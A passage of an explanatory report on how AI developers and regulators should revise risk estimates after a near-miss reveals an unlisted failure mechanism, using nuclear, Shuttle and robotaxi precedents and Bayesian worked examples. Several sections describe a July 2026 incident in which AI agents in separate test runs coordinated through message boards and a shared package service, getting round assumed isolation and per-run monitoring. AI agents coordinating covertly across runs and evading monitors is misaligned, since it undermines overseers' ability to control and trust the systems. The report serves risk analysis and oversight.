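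Cruise's driverless cars had driven about five million miles by then. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between about 5% and 39%. The accident was therefore consistent with the estimate but did little to confirm it, because one collision in five million miles fits any rate between about one in 900,000 miles and one in 200 million miles. The estimate also covered only similar collisions, not every way in which pulling over could hurt someone.

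Later driving never properly tested the repair. Cruise suspended its driverless service that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The second case involved the opposite behaviour. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the road. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars had passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed.

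Such a system can work on ordinary days and still fail in a power cut. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help every hour, at random times. About 17 staff would be busy on average, so a team of 20 could usually cope. If a power cut made all 1,000 cars ask for help at once, the same 20 people would need 50 minutes to answer them all. A risk model that treated each car's need for help as independent would miss this, much as the draft Reactor Safety Study missed a fire that disabled duplicate equipment.

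Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce requests in another power cut, but the backlog could return if a different event, such as a flood, caused many cars to send requests at once.

The two failures had different causes. In the first, one car moved when it should have stayed still, whereas Waymo's later stoppage left many cars stuck. That stoppage more closely resembled an earlier incident in August 2023, when several Cruise cars blocked streets in San Francisco and Cruise blamed a mobile network overloaded by a music festival. Cruise was short of network capacity and Waymo was short of staff, but in both cases many cars needed remote help at the same time and there wasn't enough for all of them.

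### How well did the repairs work?

The repair at Davis-Besse lasted better than NASA's first one because it covered more. Regular inspection can find a crack in any nozzle, including one that cracks for a reason nobody expected. NASA's first repair removed one ramp and left the foam elsewhere on the tank as it was. OpenAI's failed repair of July 2026 was similarly narrow because it replaced a single service. The developer has an equivalent choice between blocking the channel that agents used in the near-miss and monitoring for cooperation through any channel.

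There is less evidence on whether first estimates are too low. Browns Ferry is the only one of these cases in which analysts made a numerical estimate for the new mechanism that later studies could check. That estimate was probably too low for the plants of 1975, but nobody knows by how much. The larger errors were in figures already in the models, such as the chance of a clogged sump or the severity of a foam strike.

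The discoveries also differed in whether they led people to look for other gaps. At Davis-Besse, the long shutdown gave the owner time to find the sump and pump faults within eight months. The response to Browns Ferry was slower but broader. An NRC history counts the fire among three early events that sped up the regulator's move from fixed rules towards quantitative risk analysis. After STS-112, NASA kept flying while its engineers investigated, and Columbia launched before they had finished.

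These examples are famous, so they cannot show how often narrow repairs fail. Inquiries, recall filings and press reports record the repairs that failed or followed a serious scare. If an engineer notices a gap and adds a pathway, and the problem never recurs, there may be no public record. Suppose 5 of 50 narrow repairs failed, a rate of 10%. If reports described all 5 failures but only 5 of the 45 successes, a reader would see a failure rate of 50%.

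The bias can also make repairs look more effective than they are. A repair may appear to have worked only because the conditions that would defeat it have not yet occurred, and this could be true of Waymo's. The NRC's precursor programme, which produced the Davis-Besse analysis, is less selective than a collection of famous cases because it routinely assesses events at nuclear plants, including many that never make the news. Anyone compiling a comparable record for AI would need to track each repair after the incident and note whether the same mechanism later caused a failure in a different way.

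## How far should confidence in the other estimates fall?

A good repair can stop mechanism D from causing another incident, but the hypothetical developer still has its old estimates for pathways A, B and C. How much it should trust them depends mainly on why its analysts missed D. The omission may have been a one-off, an assumption behind several estimates may have been wrong, or the method may be weak enough to cast doubt on every estimate it produced. If the method may be at fault, the expected risk from A, B and C could nearly double or hardly change, depending on how strongly the omission suggests that the method is weak.

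### What a wider range does to the expected risk

"Lower confidence" can mean a wider range around the same estimate or a higher expected risk. An analyst who put the yearly risk at 0.5%, give or take a factor of two, widens the range by changing that to a factor of five. An analyst who moves from 0.5% to 0.9% raises the expected risk, which is the average of all the values the analyst considers possible, weighted by how probable each one is. The developer's 1% limit applies to the expected risk because that average is the analyst's overall probability of a catastrophe.

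Widening the range often raises the expected risk as well, because an estimate that is too low by some factor misses more risk than an estimate that is too high by the same factor adds. Suppose the 0.5% is equally likely to be too low or too high by a factor of two. The true figure is then 1% or 0.25%, for an average of 0.625%. If the error is a factor of five, the true figure is 2.5% or 0.1%, for an average of 1.3%.

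If the possible values follow a lognormal curve, with median m and a standard deviation of σ on the logarithmic scale, the average is

m × e^(σ²/2)

The median is the central estimate, with half the probability on either side. The table holds it at 0.5%.

| 90% range, as a factor either way | Range | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% to 1% | 0.55% |
| 3 | 0.17% to 1.5% | 0.62% |
| 5 | 0.1% to 2.5% | 0.81% |
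| 10 | 0.05% to 5% | 1.33% |

The expected risk reaches the 1% limit when the factor is about seven. A developer could therefore exceed its limit without anyone changing the central estimate.

This result depends on two conditions. First, the errors must be multiplicative, which is plausible here because the probability of a pathway is usually the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the analysts' doubt were instead "0.5%, give or take 0.2 percentage points", the average would stay at 0.5%. Second, the median must stay fixed as the range widens. If the analysts had already meant 0.5% as an average over everything they thought possible, a wider range would imply a lower median and leave the expected risk unchanged. Few risk reports make clear whether their figure is a median or an average.

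### How narrow experts' ranges tend to be

Physics has a long record of experts' errors because later measurements show how far off earlier ones were. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) found that the uncertainties reported for historical measurements and recommended values consistently understated the actual errors. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% fell outside a range that should have excluded only 2%.

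CCSP's *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a review draft from a US government climate programme, describes the same pattern in estimates of the speed of light. For about 25 years early in the last century, the error bars on the recommended value excluded today's best estimate, even though they were meant to allow for every source of uncertainty. Laboratory studies of people's guesses about well-known quantities found larger errors. The true value should have fallen in the outermost 2% of people's ranges 2% of the time, but did so between 5% and 50% of the time.

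Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, tried to derive a correction from such records. He paired old measurements in nuclear and particle physics with much more precise recent ones, 340 pairs in total, and divided each old measurement's error by its originally reported standard error. If errors followed a normal curve, about 5% would exceed two standard errors, but 15 to 30% did. About 5% exceeded four standard errors, roughly 700 times the share that a normal curve predicts. The true shares may be higher, because he left out errors of ten or more standard errors to exclude major mistakes.

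Forecasts did worse than measurements. Shlyakhter compared the United Nations' 1973 population projections with the figures for 1985, and American energy projections made in 1983, 1985 and 1987 with the results for 1990. The later energy forecasts were somewhat more accurate, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so they were about as overconfident as before.

To describe these errors, he assumed that experts understate their standard deviation by a random factor, and used a number u for how large that factor tends to be. When u is zero, the errors follow a normal curve. Measurements fit a u of about 1, and the population and energy projections fit a u of about 3. For large errors, the chance of missing by more than x stated standard deviations is roughly

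e^(−x ÷ (0.7u + 0.6))

To contain the true value 95% of the time, a range must therefore extend about 3.8 stated standard deviations on either side when u is 1, and about 8 when u is 3, instead of the usual 1.96. Suppose the developer's stated 95% range for its 0.5% estimate is a factor of three either way. Applying the correction to the logarithm of the risk widens this to a factor of about 8 when u is 1, and about 90 when u is 3. When u is 3, the range runs from under 0.01% to over 40%, and the expected risk depends mostly on the extreme upper end.

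Estimates of AI catastrophe resemble energy forecasts more than laboratory measurements, so the larger factor is hard to dismiss. But these records justify doubt about the developer's range whether or not a near-miss happens. Because they include errors in both directions, they give no reason to think that the central estimate is too low. They also give no reason to think that it became less reliable when D appeared.

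### Three reasons for an omission

The most benign explanation is an isolated gap, in which the analysts overlooked D for a reason specific to D, such as an unusual piece of equipment, and did sound work on the other pathways. The corrosion at Davis-Besse, for example, was no evidence about whether the sump would clog. Everett and Dezfuli argue more generally that analysts have usually investigated known causes of failure until they understand them reasonably well, so undiscovered causes are probably unrelated to the known ones. If the gap is isolated, the developer adds D to the model and leaves the estimates for A, B and C unchanged.

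A failed shared assumption affects all the estimates that depend on it, but only those. Henrion and Fischhoff recount that Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge turned out, 15 years later, to be wrong by 0.6%, or three times his stated standard error, because he had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Any constant calculated from his result was also wrong. The remedy was to correct the viscosity and redo the calculations that depended on it. Measurements that didn't use the viscosity of air were unaffected.

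Isolation between test runs could have the same role in an AI risk model. In the earlier example, pathway A relied on the premise that agents cannot pool their discoveries. Suppose pathway B also relies on that premise, pathway C does not, and the analysts are again 50% confident that the premise will hold.

| Pathway | If isolation holds | If isolation fails | At 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
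| A | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| B | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| C | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Total | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Adding 0.3% for D brings the total to 1.3%. Before the recalculation, pathways A and B were rated equally dangerous. A is now rated twice as dangerous as B, so it deserves more of the developer's attention. Multiplying every estimate by the same number would have kept the two equal.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models share the assumption that their parameters are independent, and that modellers can rarely justify it. For example, an AI system that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for evading detection. Suppose an attack has four steps, and there is a 10% chance that the system is capable of each one. If the four are independent, the probability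 that the system can complete the attack is 1 in 10,000. If a system capable of one step is always capable of the rest, the probability is 10%. If an incident showed such a link, analysts would therefore have to recalculate every pathway that multiplied the probabilities of those steps together. Checking for links in advance is laborious, because a model with five parameters has ten pairs to examine and a model with ten parameters has 45.

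The remaining explanation is a weak method or team. CCSP describes an experiment by Lichtenstein and colleagues that shows how one feature of a method can distort a whole set of estimates. They asked people how many Americans die each year from various causes, after telling one group that motor accidents killed 50,000 people a year and another that electrocution killed about 1,000. The second group's estimates were systematically lower, whatever the cause of death. If an AI developer gave its experts a reassuringly low example before they estimated A, B and C, it could lower all three estimates in the same way.

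Some mistakes by an expert do not lower confidence in the other estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes an expert who was asked how AI would change a risk factor and gave a number three times lower than the starting value, apparently because they had ignored that value. Another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, although solving a harder task should imply a larger effect. Estimates from other experts on a panel can dilute such slips, but not an error that the whole panel shares, for example if everyone misjudges what success on a benchmark means for real attacks.

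*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the largest recent set of AI risk estimates, from 272 experts who considered 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% probability of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if present trends continue. All 24 estimates came from one survey method, so a flaw in that method could have inflated or deflated every one. Comparing the estimates with each other would not reveal the flaw.

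### The common error factor

A common error factor is a single multiplier for the error that the same method or team may have put into every estimate. Suppose that before the near-miss, the developer thought there was a 20% chance that its method was weak and understated all three risks fivefold. The true total would then be 2.5% instead of 0.5%. The expected total was

0.80 × 0.5% + 0.20 × 2.5% = 0.9%

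Then the near-miss happens through D, which the method had not listed. The new odds that the method is weak are the old odds, 20 to 80 or 0.25, multiplied by the likelihood ratio (Bayes' theorem). This ratio is how many times more probable the near-miss was if the method is weak than if it is sound.

If the near-miss was five times as likely under a weak method, the odds become 1.25 and the probability that the method is weak rises to 56%. The expected total is then 0.44 × 0.5% + 0.56 × 2.5%, or about 1.6%. If the near-miss was only 1.5 times as likely, the odds become 0.375, the probability rises to 27%, and the expected total is about 1.05%. If it was equally likely whether or not the method is weak, the expected total would stay at 0.9%. These totals cover only A, B and C, and D adds another 0.3%.

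The starting probability matters too. The next table gives the expected total from A, B and C for different combinations.

| Chance of a weak method beforehand | Before the near-miss | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60% | 0.65% | 0.92% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 0.90% | 1.05% | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.4% |

No entry can exceed 2.5%, because the developer considered only an accurate method and one whose estimates were five times too low. If the real error were twentyfold, updating could not reveal it. The closed-list problem therefore also affects the analysts' beliefs about their own method.

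The factor could also be below one. In the experiment on causes of death, people overestimated rare causes by about a hundredfold on average and underestimated common ones. A cautious team that imagines disasters vividly might likewise overstate the probability of each disaster on its list and still leave others off. Allowing for the chance that the developer's estimates are too high would reduce the table's totals only slightly, because correcting even a fivefold overstatement would lower the 0.5% by at most 0.4 percentage points.

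A common error across the three pathways cannot partly cancel out, as separate errors can. If each estimate has a 90% range of a factor of five either way, the expected total is about 0.81% whether the errors are common or independent. But the total has a 5% chance of exceeding 2.5% if the error is common, and a 5% chance of exceeding about 2% if the errors are independent. Evidence about D can affect the estimate for A only because a common error lets the analysts learn about one pathway from another.

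### What could set the likelihood ratio

The most useful evidence is how foreseeable the mechanism was. Suppose a sound method would have listed a mechanism like D 90% of the time and a weak one 50% of the time. The weak method is then five times as likely to omit it (50% versus 10%). For a more obscure mechanism, a sound method might succeed 40% of the time and a weak one 10%, which makes the weak method only 1.5 times as likely to omit it (90% versus 60%). If nobody could have foreseen the mechanism, both methods would have omitted it, so the omission doesn't help distinguish them.

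The most surprising near-misses reveal the least about the quality of the analysts. They are a reason to expect more surprises from the technology, and so to hold a larger reserve, but a poor reason to multiply the estimates for A, B and C. An omission that looks embarrassing in hindsight is a stronger reason to doubt those estimates.

Foreseeability is hard to judge after an incident, because almost any mechanism seems obvious once explained. Written records from before the incident are a better guide. If several independent teams spent months looking for ways a system could fail and none described D, a sound method would probably have missed it too. If nobody had looked, the lack of earlier warnings is little evidence of how hard D was to find. A developer that never examined how test runs could interact may have competent estimators and a poor search plan. It is more worrying if the developer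 examined exactly that and found nothing.

Before the July attack on Hugging Face, outsiders had described the general danger but apparently not the route through a package service, so the exact route was harder to foresee. OpenAI's staff had already seen message boards, which is stronger evidence because it required no imagination. It suggests that the process failed to turn what employees knew into a pathway, and for that kind of failure a ratio of five seems more reasonable than 1.5.

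That ratio concerns skill at listing dangers, but the common error factor concerns skill at estimating them, and a team may have one skill without the other. Suppose half of the teams that underestimate risks are poor at listing them, compared with only a fifth of the teams that estimate well. Teams that list risks poorly omit a mechanism like D 50% of the time, and teams that list them well omit it 10% of the time. Teams that underestimate would then omit D 30% of the time (the average of 50% and 10%), and teams that estimate well would omit it 18% of the time. The ratio falls from five to about 1.7, and the developer's expected total falls from 1.6% to about 1.1%.

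Nobody has measured how closely skill at listing failure modes goes with skill at estimating their probabilities in AI risk analysis. The connection may be loose in nuclear risk analysis, where the 1975 study's estimate for the causes it listed held up fairly well despite its omissions, but this evidence comes from only one accident.

### Learning from a method's past performance

A more direct test is to compare earlier estimates with what happened. López Droguett and Mosleh (2008), in *Bayesian Methodology for Model Uncertainty Using Model Performance Data*, treat a model as a source of information about an unknown quantity and assess its reliability from predictions paired with experimental observations. They apply the method to physical models used in fire risk analysis. If such a model had usually predicted temperatures that were too low, an analyst would raise its next prediction and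 use the scatter of past errors to set the range around the adjusted value.

López Droguett and Mosleh (2013), in *Integrated treatment of model and parameter uncertainties through a Bayesian approach*, show that model averaging and the uncertainty factor, a multiplier that an analyst applies to a model's result, are both special cases of their framework under certain conditions. A common error factor therefore has some theoretical basis. The framework can also handle models that depend on one another, which matters when teams share data or training.

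The developer has no catastrophes to compare with its predictions, but it may have predicted lesser incidents. Suppose it had forecast two incidents a year through pathways A, B and C, using the same method. If the method understates every risk fivefold, the true rate is ten a year. Three happen. For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the likelihood ratio is

5³ × e^(−8) ≈ 0.04

Three incidents in a year are about 24 times more likely if the forecast of two was accurate than if the method is weak. The omission of D raised the probability of a weak method to 56%, but this evidence lowers it to about 5% and the expected total to 0.6%. A single year of ordinary incidents can therefore outweigh a spectacular omission. But the incident count does not test the last step of each pathway, from an incident to a catastrophe.

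The developer's incident record can also be reassuring, because 11 of the 12 incidents came through mechanisms the method had listed. Suppose a sound list covers 95% of incidents and a weak one 75%. The omission of D was five times as likely under a weak list, but each of the other 11 incidents was 0.79 times as likely. For all 12 together, the likelihood ratio is 5 × 0.79¹¹, or about 0.37. If the developer chose its 20% probability of a weak method before any of the incidents, that probability should fall to about 8% and the expected total to 0.67%. If the 20% already took account of the first 11, only D is new evidence, and the ratio is five. The 11 successes are also weaker evidence for the method if staff noticed those incidents because they were watching for the listed mechanisms.

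AI developers would struggle to assemble these records. Jackson and colleagues report concerns that companies publicise successes more than failures, that incident records often lack detail about what the AI system did, and that estimates of damage vary widely between sources. Experts on cyberattacks can at least consult decades of data on vulnerabilities and breaches, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biosecurity has no comparable database of attacks. Estimates of how much AI would help a biological attacker depend on experts' reasoning about attacks that have never happened, so there is little past performance to learn from.

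A good record for one AI system may also be a poor guide to the next. López Droguett and Mosleh (2014) extend their method in *Bayesian Treatment of Model Uncertainty for Partially Applicable Models* to include analysts' beliefs about the credibility and quality of a model that only partly fits the problem. The developer can use this to include its doubts about applying an old risk model to a new AI system, but it must again judge how large those doubts are.

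### The case for each position

One argument for leaving the other estimates alone is that the near-miss is evidence only about D. The analysts studied A, B and C separately, and nothing in the near-miss contradicts what they found. People also overreact to dramatic events. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure and so overestimate its likelihood relative to more common risks. In the study of causes of death, people overestimated deaths from botulism, which gets extensive news coverage, and underestimated deaths from strokes, which get little. A developer that raised every estimate after each incident might also discourage its staff from reporting new mechanisms.

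The case for leaving the other estimates unchanged is convincing when an investigation shows that the gap was isolated. It is weaker when nobody has checked whether those estimates rely on the assumption that failed, because leaving them unchanged then means assuming that they don't.

One reason to scale all the estimates is that the same people made them, with the same blind spots and probably the same starting assumptions. Shlyakhter found similar overconfidence in particle physics, soil measurements and population forecasts, and suggested that common habits of thought might be responsible. If overconfidence is that general, it probably affected more than the pathway the analysts left out. A multiplier is also quick to apply and keeps the pathways in the same order, so the developer can still use its model to choose between repairs. Jackson and colleagues make a related point that different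 models may give different estimates of the expected damage but identify the same safeguard as most valuable.

But a multiplier can make a correction look more precise than our knowledge justifies. It adjusts the estimates for pathways A and C by the same factor, even though A depends on isolation and C doesn't. Shlyakhter acknowledged a similar concern about his own default factors, which don't account for the specifics of a particular study.

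The case for no longer trusting the estimates at all comes from safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI system would not help cyberattackers. The method uses the term "defeater" for a doubt that might undermine part of the argument. If investigators confirm the doubt, or can neither confirm nor refute it, the claim it targets becomes unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the conclusion that the system is safe. Under this rule, a developer that has just learned its list of failure modes was incomplete can't claim to be within its 1% limit until it has rebuilt the argument.

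Barrett and colleagues also show that small doubts about each part of an argument can add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. They examined a fragment of the safety case, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. The claim depended on all seven of its components holding, so 95% confidence in it required about 99.3% confidence in each. If a near-miss lowered confidence in each component from 99.3% to 97%, and the doubts were independent, confidence in the claim would fall to about 81%. If the drop instead came from a 2.3% chance that a single shared flaw invalidated all seven components, confidence in the claim would fall only to about 93%. Analysts therefore need to know whether the doubts share a source, as well as how large they are.

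Giving up the numbers altogether is difficult to justify, because an unsupported estimate may still be correct. The developer still has to choose between running its systems, restricting them and shutting them down, and pathway A may still be the best place to spend money on safety. The sensible course is to keep using the estimates for some purposes but not others. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that many AI risk models might in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can help a developer compare safeguards, but it cannot show that the total risk is below a limit.

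The three positions compete only if the analysts are sure why they missed D. Usually they will not be. Suppose that after an investigation they think it 50% likely that the gap was isolated, 30% likely that isolation has failed for every pathway that relies on it, and 20% likely that the method is weak. The expected total from A, B and C is

0.5 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 1.2%

More investigation could move this to anywhere between 0.5% and 2.5%. The shared assumption is the easiest of the three to check, because the analysts can ask whether each estimate would change if agents could communicate. They should do this before they choose a common error factor. Otherwise they may apply a general multiplier where they could have made a specific correction in an afternoon.

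### Counting the same doubt twice

The common error factor should correct only the estimates for listed pathways, and the reserve should cover unlisted failure modes. A near-miss can be a reason to raise both the factor and the reserve, since a weak method probably underestimates some dangers and misses others. But raising both for the same missing risk would count that risk twice.

Historical ratios make it easy to count the same error twice. Multiplying the developer's 0.5% by five gives 2.5%, and so does adding a reserve of four times the known risk. The Shuttle's history could support either adjustment, because its ratio combines underestimated dangers with missing ones. But if the developer updates its common error factor, which brings the expected total for A, B and C to 1.6%, and then adds a reserve of four times that amount, the result is about 8%, more than three times what the Shuttle's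 ratio alone would give.

A developer can avoid this by using only the historical ratio, which gives a total of 2.5%. Alternatively, it can apply the common error factor to A, B and C and add a separate reserve only for unlisted mechanisms. With a reserve of 0.5%, the total would be 2.1%. This reserve should be a fixed amount, because a reserve defined as a multiple of the known risk would grow with the factor.

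If the analysts missed D because they assumed runs were isolated, and they have already recalculated A and B without that assumption, the omission is much weaker evidence of a general flaw in their method. Raising the common error factor as much as if the omission were unexplained would count the same mistake twice in A and B. Shlyakhter recommended applying a default factor only after analysts have worked out the uncertainty by a standard method, and stating it clearly so that others can easily reverse it. Following that advice, the developer would publish the original 0.5%, the recalculated pathways, the common error factor and the reserve as separate figures.

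## What should a developer or regulator change after such a near-miss?

Once a near-miss has exposed an unlisted mechanism, the developer has to turn its doubts into decisions. A reasonable procedure has five steps, though no standards body has adopted it in this form:

1. Find out why the analysts missed the mechanism.
2. Add the mechanism to the risk model, with a wide range around its estimate.
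3. Trace every conclusion that relied on the assumption that failed.
4. Revise the reserve for failure modes that are still unlisted.
5. Restate the total risk and how much confidence it deserves.

The investigation comes first because its result determines how much else has to change. Existing AI rules and company policies cover several of these steps, but none of the rules or policies discussed below clearly requires the tracing.

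### Applying the procedure to the July attack

OpenAI seems to have assumed that its test runs could not cooperate, but in July 2026 they did. Part of the reason is that what some employees knew about the message boards never reached the leaders who needed it. OpenAI's explanation is incomplete because it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents in training and testing.

According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to complete such explanations by investigating whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably remove the causes. The researchers would need to run the models, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases, and they might also remove parts of that data to see how the behaviour changes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so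 a developer that keeps its systems running in the meantime needs provisional estimates.

OpenAI's new response protocol will list "unauthorized cross-agent or cross-run coordination" among the behaviours that may require escalation, but OpenAI has not published a probability for this mechanism. The invented developer estimated the annual probability of its equivalent, pathway D, at 0.3%, which could be the average of a very wide range. If the median is 0.11% and the 90% range extends a factor of ten either way, that range runs from about 0.01% to 1.1%. There is then about a 6% chance that the true figure for D alone is above the developer's 1% limit, which nobody could tell from the 0.3% estimate.

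The tracing should cover conclusions as well as numbers. At an AI company, at least three kinds of conclusion might depend on runs being isolated from each other. The first is the result of an ability test. A single agent's score understates what a cooperating group can do, and it may overstate what the agent can do alone if other agents helped it during the test. The second is the claim that monitoring works, because a monitor that reads one run at a time can miss a plan spread across hundreds of runs. The third is any finding that an agent respects its limits, if the testers never exposed it to pressure from other agents.

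Tracing changes pathways A and B for the developer, since both relied on isolation, but it doesn't change C. The next table adds a fixed reserve of 0.5%. Its last column shows the position after a repair raises the analysts' confidence in isolation from 50% to 95%, assuming that D can happen only if isolation fails.

| Yearly risk | Before the near-miss | After the near-miss | After rebuilding isolation |
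|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway A | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.24% |
| Pathway B | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.21% |
| Pathway C | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pathway D | not listed | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Reserve | none | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Total | 0.5% | 1.8% | 1.08% |

Even perfect isolation would leave the total risk exactly at the 1% limit, with 0.5% from the original pathways and 0.5% from the reserve. To get comfortably below the limit, the developer must also reduce another risk or justify a smaller reserve. The common error factor stays the same because the failed assumption already explains the omission.

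### Recording the doubt in a safety case

A developer can record these changes in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of whether a system is safe to deploy. A safety case limited to deployment would not have covered the July attack, which happened during testing, so training and testing need their own safety cases.

Eliminative argumentation is a way to build a safety case by listing the reasons to doubt each claim, called defeaters, and eliminating them one at a time. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed it at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They distinguish doubts about the claim, the evidence for it, and the inference from that evidence to the claim.

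Suppose the claim is that test runs are isolated from one another. Messages between agents in different runs would show that the claim is false. Finding that security testers never tried the package service would weaken the evidence for it. The inference from "no internet access" to "isolated" would be open to doubt because runs without internet access can still reach one another through a shared service.

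The method expresses confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified. If the developer had raised four doubts about isolation and answered them all, its score was four out of four. The near-miss adds a fifth doubt, and the score drops to four out of five until somebody answers it. The score is not a probability. Like a list of pathways, it covers only what somebody thought of, so a team that thought of only one doubt and answered it would also have a perfect score.

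The change should cover every system that the near-miss casts doubt on. When OpenAI replaced its package service, it addressed the doubt about that installation but not about shared services in general.

Under Assurance 2.0, a claim is unsupported while a serious doubt about it is unresolved. Analysts also record the doubts that remain, and may accept one if they argue that its risk is small enough, both alone and in combination with the other open doubts. The developer might record that agents could still find a channel its monitors do not cover, that this would raise pathway A from 0.24% towards 1%, and that the security team will search for such channels every month. A reviewer could then check whether the searches took place. The same record should include the reserve, which allows for doubts that nobody can describe.

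### What the EU Code requires

The most detailed provisions are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models. The chapter is part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign voluntarily as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act.

Signatories to the Code must decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable after "incorporating a safety margin". The Code sets no minimum size for the margin, but it must account for possible weaknesses in the assessment, such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", and for the chance that somebody or something will get round the safeguards. A near-miss through a mechanism missing from the risk model is evidence about how accurate such assessments have been, so a signatory that left its margin unchanged afterwards would need to explain why.

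A company can also promise a margin that it cannot measure. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy included a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed some of its tests to establish this buffer, and that it lacked techniques to predict the buffer with confidence. It had relied on observations and rough predictions instead.

Under the Code, near-misses count as information for identifying risks. They can also require a company to update its Model Report, in which it justifies its decision to release a model. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has "materially undermined" the justification. One example of such grounds is a near-miss "involving the model or a similar model", so a near-miss at OpenAI could require Anthropic to update a report too.

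The company must also state in advance the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification would no longer hold, which is close to a list of defeaters. Although a company can't list a mechanism it hasn't foreseen, it can list the failure of an assumption without knowing what might cause it. For example, the condition "test runs turn out not to be isolated" would have covered the July attack even if nobody had thought of a message board.

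An update calls for a full risk assessment, from identifying the risks to deciding whether they are acceptable, but the company need not repeat earlier parts that are "still appropriate". An estimate that relied on a failed assumption is hardly still appropriate, and the Code tells companies to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, so it is reasonable to read the Code as requiring a company to recalculate such an estimate. However, no provision explicitly requires the company to show that it looked for other estimates with the same weakness.

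An internal model may have no Model Report to update, because companies write these reports before putting a model on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the July attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was publicly available, so its report would be the obvious one to update.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards for every threat Anthropic covers, and give an overall assessment. Anthropic therefore has to revisit all its main risks regularly, whether or not an incident has involved them.

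The policy requires an extra analysis between reports only for certain models, including a publicly released model that is significantly more capable than any Anthropic has already analysed in public, and an internal model that could pose significantly greater risks. A near-miss triggers an analysis only if it convinces Anthropic that an internal model belongs in that group. This hardly mattered in summer 2026, because the August report came soon after the July disclosures. But if a near-miss happened just after a report, the next full assessment could be six months away.

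Each report must also look back at changes in safeguards, decisions to use new models internally, and missed safety goals. Anthropic does not have to compare its earlier risk estimates with later incidents, although that comparison would help show whether its method is reliable. Outside reviewers could make the comparison, but the policy requires outside review only when a trust that oversees the company asks for it, or when a report has important redactions and covers AI that has largely automated or dramatically accelerated AI research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the reports a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

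OpenAI's plan of action after the July attack covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. It includes audits to find "novel failure modes" that existing tests might miss, and more training for situations where agents interact. These measures should help OpenAI find more failure mechanisms, but the plan does not include a review of risk estimates that the attack did not affect.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the EU and Californian rules. The framework applies to models the company has released. It also covers internal models "in some cases", where the danger is that a model evades human oversight. The July attack shows why those cases matter. OpenAI expects to update the framework as its processes and the regulations change.

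After a near-miss, a regulator could require the company to name the assumption that failed, list every risk estimate that had relied on it, and state whether each estimate had changed. This would take far less work than a new risk assessment, and a reviewer could check the result against the previous report. The requirement would not help if the company named the wrong assumption, so the regulator would also need access to the investigation.

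### The case against relying on numbers

The procedure assumes that revised numbers are worth having. The sociologist John Downer gives a reason to doubt this in *737-Cabriolet* (2011), which introduced the term "epistemic accident" for an accident caused by a false belief that was reasonable for engineers to hold at the time.

His main example is an Aloha Airlines flight in April 1988. A large section of the cabin roof tore off a Boeing 737 in mid-air, killing a flight attendant, though the pilots landed the plane. The designers had expected any crack in the metal skin to stop at a reinforcing strip and open a small flap, which would release the pressure safely. Instead, many tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined up. Tests and experience had supported the designers' expectation, so more diligence under the same assumptions would probably not have corrected it.

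Downer contrasts epistemic accidents, which result from engineers' false beliefs, with Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", in which small failures combine by chance in a complex system. A chance combination is unlikely to recur, but an epistemic accident can happen again in any aircraft built on the same false belief until engineers correct that belief. Downer also expects epistemic accidents to be more common in innovative technology, because engineers have had less time to test their beliefs.

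The July attack fits this description only in part. OpenAI may have had good reasons to trust its isolation before May 2026, but it continued to do so afterward partly because information was not passed on. Better communication could have prevented the attack, though better estimates might not have.

Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, make a mathematical version of the objection. Let Fₜ stand for everything engineers know by time t, and let Xₜ be 1 if a safety system is available at that time and 0 if it is not. Engineers can then try to estimate

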